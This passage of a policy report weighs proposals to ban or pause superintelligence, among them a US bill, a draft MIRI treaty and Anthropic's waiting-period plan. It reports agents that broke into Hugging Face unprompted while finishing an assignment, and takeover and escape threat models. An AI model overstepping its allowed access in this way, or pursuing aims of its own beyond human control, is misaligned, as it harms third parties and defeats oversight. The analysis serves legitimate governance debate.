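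The permanent ban is harder to justify without the takeover claim. It would forbid a system for being better than people at most tasks, even if its developer had shown that it was secure, obedient and useless to terrorists. The remaining hazard arguments justify keeping such a system off the market only until its developer has shown this, and the bill's licensing process could do that.

One argument for a permanent ban still holds. An obedient superintelligence would give its owner immense power, and better safety engineering would increase that power. Sanders, who often attacks "oligarchs", clearly cares about this. But the problem is one of ownership, and there are other remedies for it, such as the sovereign wealth fund he had proposed in June, financed by a one-off tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

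The definition based on disempowering humanity is less tied to the successor framing than it sounds, because it is based on what a system is able to do, not on its motives. The sponsors' summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. A general planning a coup could use a system with that ability, and the wording would cover the system even if it acted only on his orders.

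### Would the bill ban today's models?

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September used a lower standard than the bill they introduced three weeks later. The summary covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only equalled people would meet the summary's standard but not the bill's.

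Others use the term even more loosely. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that frontier models now make in an afternoon mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal. He uses "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", and the foundation has renamed its AI programme accordingly. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". NIST, the federal standards agency, applies the phrase to its AI work in general on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which it revised a week after Trump's speech.

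| Text | Whom the system must beat | At how much |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the Statement | All humans, significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Press release for the Statement | All humans | Most cognitive tasks |
| Summary of the Act | "Human" performance, which it need only match | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| The Act as introduced | "Human" performance | Most domains or tasks |
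| Hammond | Human experts | Multiple dimensions |

A court would have to decide which human the bill means. Suppose the court accepts a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model outperforms a typical adult at 85 of them, a typical professional in the relevant field at 60, and the best person alive at 15. The model would be illegal if "human" means a typical adult or a professional, but legal if it means the best person alive. Current models already write software, translate, summarise legal documents and prove theorems better than most adults, so a prosecutor who chose the typical adult as the standard would have a serious case against them.

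The phrase "most domains or tasks" also requires a way to count them. A model that translates between any two of 100 languages can translate in 9,900 directions, and no human can manage more than a small fraction of those. Translation alone could outweigh law, medicine and engineering if each direction counts as a task, but it would hardly matter if all translation counts as one domain. A statute could settle this by naming the tests, but developers could then train a model to score just below the limit while keeping most of its abilities.

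A more immediate problem is that today's models may already have some of the precursor traits. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers, both of which the bill lists as forbidden traits. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also forbids the capacity to automate research at any speed.

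The capacity to deceive humans is even more common, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a literal reading would make it a crime to keep such a model on a laptop while being at least reckless about this capacity. A judge might well read "deceive" more narrowly, to mean deception that nobody asked for. Casar evidently wants a narrower law too, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and praised the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring.

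If the list does cover every frontier model, the licensing system would have almost nothing to license. A company could apply only after removing the forbidden traits, a process the new department is supposed to supervise. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but the model would still have the capacity to help, which the bill forbids.

Lists of traits have caused trouble in other laws. From 1994 to 2004 the United States banned certain semi-automatic rifles, partly by listing features, and manufacturers sold very similar rifles without them, so the law missed guns that legislators had meant to cover. The superintelligence bill is more likely to cover systems that legislators don't mean to ban, because the traits it lists are abilities that come with general competence, and a developer can't remove them the way a gunmaker removes a bayonet mount.

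### The objections and the sponsors' replies

Some critics of the bill want strict regulation. Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, supports an AI agency and would consider a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent American ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also argues that the bill is naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, that authoritarians could exploit its unclear rules, and that it concentrates on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

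The last complaint is weaker than it was, because the July break-in actually happened and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now expect superintelligence as early as 2027. His point about permanence is stronger. He prefers a formula from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let work continue on narrow tools and systems well below the frontier, but developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they can align, control and oversee them.

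Aguirre's formula doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, because it compares new systems with the current frontier and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Somebody would still have to decide how much assurance is enough, but regulators make that kind of judgement about aircraft and drugs. The formula also gives companies a reason to do safety research, since success would let them proceed. Under the bill's ban, a company that solved the problem of control would still need Congress to change the law.

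The Trump administration prefers not to have a new regulator. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed principles in early September that advise against AI-specific regulators and favour existing rules for each sector. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Casar responded that companies' voluntary promises, based on their own tolerance for risk, are "not how this works in any other industry". Both men want AI treated like other technologies, but Kratsios would rely on existing regulators, while Casar thinks AI should have its own, as other industries do.

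The most common objection concerns China. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the AI industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. To address this, the bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the sponsors' summary also mentions export controls. The American ban would not wait for those agreements, so the United States would stop before negotiating them.

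Whether stopping alone is reckless depends on whether superintelligence could be controlled. If nobody could control it, a country would gain nothing by building it first, and stopping alone would at least remove one of the most likely sources of disaster. If it would be powerful but controllable, stopping alone would give an advantage to whoever continued. The precursor ban raises a more ordinary version of the same worry. A model that can break into computers can also help their owners find weaknesses, and American defenders would lose that help while foreign attackers would still have such models.

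The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans control the present Congress, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027. A British bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, also faces poor odds. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Sanders and Casar were also addressing Democrats who may run for president, and they see the issue as a priority for those candidates, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

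In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and said it might attract Republicans. Such a bill would avoid comparing machines with humans. It would also depend less on the successor framing, because runaway research is a hazard whatever the models' aims. But the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Since AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, legislators would have to specify how much help from a model to allow.

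## Proposed treaties against building superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of fifteen articles meant for every country. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted it to cover every country because they expect others to catch up if only some stop. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped building frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, companies elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

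### The premise

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) begins by claiming that if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". In the draft's preamble, the member states say they are alarmed by the prospect of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor".

Scher and colleagues separate this danger from the ones that AI poses as a tool. People could use more capable tools to make biological weapons, attack computer networks or run a police state, and rapid automation could wreck economies. They think humanity would probably survive these harms, but might not survive systems that stop being passive tools and permanently take power from people. The halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", where misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. They add that people who don't share these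 concerns may still support a halt because of the other risks.

The paper only sketches the case for expecting misalignment. Developers cannot set a model's goals by hand, current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, and users can still trick them into giving forbidden answers. The paper relies on expert opinion for the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. These estimates are guesses about something nobody has observed. Scher and colleagues reply that no government would accept even a 10% chance of extinction from any other source.

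### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would adjust the limits and coordinate inspections. Other states would have a practical reason to join, because only members would be allowed to own large numbers of AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

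The vetoes weaken enforcement against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. A member may request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own spies and satellites as well, and the draft forbids members to interfere with these.

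### The training limits

Article IV sorts training runs by compute. Members forbid any run above 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the American bill. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must use only approved training methods, report their plans, open their code and data to inspectors, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that exist when the treaty takes effect may stay in use, but nobody may give them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

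The usual estimate of the compute that a run needs is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³, operations.

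| Training run | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an existing 70-billion-parameter model to 100 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| New model, 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | Free |
| New model, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| New model, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| GPT-4, by outside estimates | 2 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden |

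In 2024, Meta released models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on about this much text. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. Under the draft, a Brazilian company could train an equivalent of the smaller model only if both foreign inspectors signed. It could not train an equivalent of the larger one unless it cut the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens, which would probably make the model worse.

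Most businesses, however, never train a model from scratch. A hospital that adapts an existing model to 100 million tokens of its own records, the equivalent of several hundred books, uses less than 0.5% of the compute at which it would have to report. Companies could keep selling their existing chatbots. Customers would not get the larger models that companies would otherwise have trained next, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

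A fixed compute limit also allows more capable AI over time. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for just over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which nobody has to report, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now. If it continued for longer, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers to keep the same abilities out of reach.

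### Research, chips and inspectors

To prevent this, Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread a training run across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body classifies as prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview such researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

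The draft cites the Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists will accept prohibitions. But the biologists there met to restart most of their research, and they later learned from that research that the dangers were small. Article VIII would leave AI researchers with fewer ways to find out whether the treaty was still necessary.

Chips are easier to control than ideas. Within 120 days, each member would register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move any not already at a declared site to one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, monitor declared sites with cameras and power meters, and rerun declared work to check it. They could also require connections between chips to be too slow for training a large model but fast enough for running a finished one. If inspectors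 could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

According to the paper, investigators could easily find a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips and probably one of 10,000, but it is unclear whether they could find one of 1,000. At the speeds the paper assumes, 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days and one the size of GPT-4's in eight months. The draft therefore relies heavily on informers and offers them and their families asylum.

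It also depends on existing models being fairly harmless to run. When the paper appeared, Scher and colleagues thought models could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once models could do a large share of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, so a treaty signed now would probably need that monitoring.

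### States outside, and the way out

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, Article XII would allow any member to stop it, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The permitted means include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, which Yudkowsky had advocated in 2023. A member using force would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

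The agreement is a ban in this report's sense because it has no end date and its articles set no conditions for lifting it. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest such conditions: years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They think this may take decades. Even if all the conditions were met, the United States or China could keep the prohibition in force by refusing to amend the agreement.

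A member may leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but first it must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them. It can still be attacked after leaving if it tries to build superintelligence. States that gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban treaty faced no similar requirement or threat.

### The articles without the takeover claim

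The substitution test removes the claim that AI might pursue aims of its own. Help with weapons, cyberattacks, theft, accidents, unemployment and concentrated power remain as reasons for a treaty.

| Article | Subject | What the remaining reasons support |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nobody builds superintelligence | A rule against dangerous uses, and a halt until safeguards exist |
| II | Definitions | The definition by destructive ability, but not the presumption that every illegal run aims at superintelligence |
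| III | Council and technical body | Some such body, for any treaty |
| IV | Training limits | Reporting and approval, but hardly a fixed ceiling |
| V | Registration of chips | All of it |
| VI | Tracking of chip production | All of it |
| VII | Checks on chip use | All of it, with more attention to existing models |
| VIII | Research limits | Limits on methods for evading inspectors or making weapons |
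| IX | Checks on researchers | Checks on those few fields |
| X | Inspections and informers | All of it |
| XI | Disputes | Some such procedure, for any treaty |
| XII | Force | Force against an imminent attack, but not against training as such |
| XIII | Tests of new models | All of it |
| XIV | Amendment | Some such procedure, for any treaty |
| XV | Duration and withdrawal | A lasting treaty, but not the surrender of all large clusters |

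The articles on monitoring chips and testing models remain the best justified, because inspectors need to know what a data centre is doing whether the danger is an AI that resists human control or a careless owner. The outright bans lose the most justification. For example, an inspector who had tested a 70-billion-parameter model and found it useless to terrorists would have little reason to refuse it under Article IV.

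Article XV, which gives the treaty unlimited duration, is a less obvious case. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also of unlimited duration, although nobody thinks nerve gas can plan. But it bans weapons while allowing the chemical industry to operate. A treaty on the same pattern would indefinitely ban using AI to design pathogens but allow people to train general-purpose models under inspection.

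### A catastrophe without a takeover

A treaty against the misuse of AI would differ from the one Scher and colleagues drafted, even if misuse could cause irreversible harm. Suppose that AI will never have aims of its own, but that a terrorist with a future model could start an epidemic that kills 100 million people. A treaty to prevent this would begin with whichever existing models could help the terrorist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and their draft leaves these in use, partly because anyone can already download many of them. A treaty against misuse would also restrict the publication of new weights, and it would have less reason to forbid a larger model that stayed on a guarded server and refused dangerous requests.

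Force is also harder to justify. Governments can deter a rival from using a weapon, as nuclear powers deter one another, because the rival decides whether to use it. They cannot deter a government that expects no harm from its project and then loses control of it, so the draft would stop the project beforehand. States have attacked weapons programmes on weaker grounds. The paper's examples include the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that governments will use force against technologies that people control, but they do not settle whether the strikes were lawful.

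The risk of an accident would justify more of the draft treaty than the risk of misuse does. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July while trying to finish an assignment. Software that did this while copying itself across the world's networks, faster than anyone could remove it, would be a hazard like mirror bacteria, and the case against mirror bacteria justifies an open-ended ban without any argument about successors. But that case depends on mirror bacteria having small benefits and no reliable containment. Frontier AI promises large benefits, and people could rebuild a computer network, at great expense, but not an ecosystem. An irreversible accident could justify the same text only if it were about as likely as the takeover that Scher and colleagues fear, about as destructive, and just as hard to prevent with less drastic measures. They do not argue that any accident meets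 these conditions. They admit that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but make an exception for superintelligence because they think it is uniquely dangerous.

### Miotti's treaty and the civil-society call

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, the group that drafted the British bill. His *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) opens with an American general's statement that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of his agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti considers this security problem the lesser worry. He argues that nuclear weapons are tools, but superintelligent systems would be "agents able to pursue their own objectives", and that international security assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons. Without the claim that these systems would pursue their own objectives, his argument would support controls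 on models that can break into computers, but he already considers such controls inadequate.

His plan is looser than MIRI's. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement, using export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deal with countries outside it. He does not mention military strikes. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes a similar sequence that starts with a ban in the United Kingdom. Both appeal to self-interest, arguing that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would overpower every government. This argument can persuade only governments that do not expect to control superintelligence themselves.

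Miotti believes inspectors could enforce the ban because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for making them, and satellites can see large data centres. Critics doubt that chips will remain a bottleneck, and Miotti himself expects this one to last only a few years. He also points out that sceptics once dismissed nuclear nonproliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on Miotti's premise the world would not survive even one such failure of a ban on superintelligence.

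Human rights organisations have joined the demand for a halt. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a joint call on frontier AI from autumn 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the supporters include members of IFEX, an international network that defends free expression. Such groups usually campaign about things that governments and companies are already doing, like censorship and surveillance, so they seem unlikely to share the successor framing. But this is only indirect evidence of why they signed, and some of the language around the call is as dark as MIRI's. On 30 September, for example, the same centre published an opinion piece called *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

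Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, connects the two concerns. In early September he warned the UN's Human Rights Council that very few men control AI and that almost nothing limits their power (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later, in an open letter quoted in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he called companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or to stop autonomous models from getting round human safeguards. Human rights law gives him grounds to object to both, since it protects people from a surveillance state and from being killed by an AI that has escaped human control.

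The two objections lead to different halts, however. A journalist whom the police track with an existing model needs limits on its use, which a moratorium on new frontier models would not provide. Concentrated power gives a rights group better grounds for stopping development, because each more capable model may add to the power of the company that owns it. Even then, the group could ask for public ownership or stronger competition law instead, and would have no obvious reason to want a worldwide halt lasting decades.

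### What restraint would cost

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, finds the basic case for restraint obvious in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety research takes time, and that everyone may die if developers build the next generation of AI before they can control it. Opponents who admit that this could happen but would never slow down are, he says, in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die". This argument supports developing the ability to slow down and using it if the evidence gets worse, but it does not show that governments should stop all large training runs today.

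He worries most about how a treaty would affect the distribution of power. International restraint tends to centralise AI development, especially if some authority must also decide when work may resume. Under the MIRI draft, for example, two governments would control the limits, their inspectors would see every medium-sized developer's code, and no other country would have a vote. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it may leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison assumes that someone will soon build a superintelligence and keep control of it. For a reader who doubts this, the danger does not justify the treaty's surveillance.

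Carlsmith also fears that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, which could more easily cheat on what inspectors cannot see, mainly work on algorithms. If secret research kept tripling algorithmic efficiency each year, the historical rate, the same chips could do about 240 times (3⁵) as much after a five-year halt. Whoever resumed first could then make a sudden leap, which Carlsmith and others call an overhang. Article VIII is meant to prevent this, but inspectors would find it the hardest article to enforce.

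A halt would also delay the benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A twenty-year delay would then mean 120 million deaths that it would have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives, so a halt that removed the danger would save far more lives than it lost. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 80 million, and the halt would lose more lives than it saved. For a 10% chance of the epidemic that kills 100 million, the expected loss is 10 million, and a delay of less than two years would lose as many.

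These calculations leave out future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct, and they assume that a halt works perfectly. They also assume that the benefits come only with superintelligence, although existing models and narrow medical AI would deliver some of them during a halt. Still, they show why a halt of decades is hard to defend without the takeover claim, while a halt of a year or two is much easier to defend.

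### What governments have said

No government has proposed anything close to the MIRI draft. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill against superintelligence, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill would direct officials to seek agreements abroad, but it has not passed.

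The UN General Assembly discussed AI at length in September 2026. Aguirre responded to what leaders said in *Statement* (2026), which was published with a summary of the week. On the Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". On the Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

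Almost anyone can endorse human control of AI, whether they fear a takeover or think of AI as a machine with a faulty off switch. Because the principle fits such different views, the declaration commits its signatories to very little. Pacing is even vaguer, since a government could claim to pace AI responsibly without ever stopping a training run.

Scher and colleagues expected a slow start and outlined a possible route in six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, including first strikes by AI on power grids and hospitals. The second stage adds notice of large training runs, and negotiation of the ban itself begins only in the third. The route builds on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That understanding restricts one use of AI and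 requires no inspections, so it is easy to accept and is little evidence that either country would let the other's officials into its data centres.

Aguirre called for measures that would not need a treaty. He said every country should license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work (in particular recursive self-improvement), and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country without its own frontier developer could bar such companies without waiting for the United States or China. It would lose access to those companies' models, and a small market would have little influence on them, but a group of countries the size of the European Union might have more.

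## Slowdowns proposed and carried out by AI companies

AI companies can also stop training frontier models without a treaty or a statute. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did so for days or weeks at a time, while their staff and chief executives asked governments for ways to slow the whole industry.

### From the July petition to the November essay

In late July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that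 competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

The petition's signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and they left open when the controls should be used, which made it easy for people with different fears to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", whereas Laura Weidinger of Google argued only that a technology as transformational as electricity should be introduced deliberately.

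In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that laboratories might need to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). That month, Sam Altman also talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

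The same month, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

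He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems that researchers need to study. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

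Altman joined the calls for a slowdown. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Donald Trump dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress followed his lead. By Amodei's account, however, a White House accord on "super intelligence" recommended industry-wide steps similar to the outside evaluators he wanted inside AI companies, and the government set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits the speed of development. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for a bill, though Trump could still veto it.

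### What Amodei rejects and what he proposes

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei considers it undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

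He proposes that legislation contain five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
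- Government would pace the frontier, for example by "blocking the training or deployment of models" whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards, in words that Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The power to block would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. In June, Amodei had asked only for government to be able to block or reverse a model's deployment. If the government blocked a company's training run, the company would in effect have to pause until its safeguards improved. Amodei rejects a halt for everyone at once, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, but he accepts halts for individual models when their developers can't show that the models are safe enough.

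Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan without waiting for a law. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. It has also promised a shorter version of the plan's waiting period and delayed a large training run.

### How a waiting period works

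Recursive self-improvement can be as limited as using a model to write code that filters data, which engineers have done for years. At the other extreme, a model would design its successor, and that successor the next, without any person intervening or understanding the work. Amodei considers this extreme dangerous and wants a line drawn somewhere between the two. He proposes that, for 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company be barred from using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

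This rule restricts one use of the model. Amodei's wording would not by itself stop a company from selling the model or using it for safety research. Research on new capabilities would also continue with older models, so a 60-day wait would usually delay the next model by less than 60 days.

Suppose a company has just trained model B, which makes its research twice as fast as the older model A did. Developing the next model, C, would take 100 days with A's help or 50 with B's. If the company must wait 60 days before using B, it continues with A and gets through 60% of the work. B then does the remaining 40% in 20 days. C arrives after 80 days instead of 50, so the wait has cost 30 days. As long as the wait ends before C is finished,

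delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model).

If B made research only 10% faster, the same wait would set research back by about five days. If B made it ten times faster, the setback would be 54 days. A waiting period therefore has little effect while models speed up research only modestly, and slows research most when it would otherwise be accelerating fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction. The delays also add up over successive models.

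The effect of the wait depends heavily on what "significantly" means, because a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none of them triggered it. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used a new model for a forbidden purpose, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies.

### How much time it would buy

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027, has estimated the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results for two milestones: an AI that matches top human researchers and fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

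| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks |
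| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls the uncertainty high. He assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, so companies could not avoid it by taking small steps. He describes these assumptions as generous. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid automation. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model as Lifland's, so they are not independent support for his. The model assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If it does not, a waiting period will delay progress less, but there will also be less reason for one.

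Anthropic has already taken the step in the last row of the table. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, but research continues in the meantime, so the delay may hardly change when anyone builds a dangerous model.

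Anthropic's other commitment may matter more, although it looks smaller. Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on the capabilities of later models until 14 days after training it. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If Anthropic kept to this commitment throughout, the forecasting model predicts a delay of weeks instead of days.

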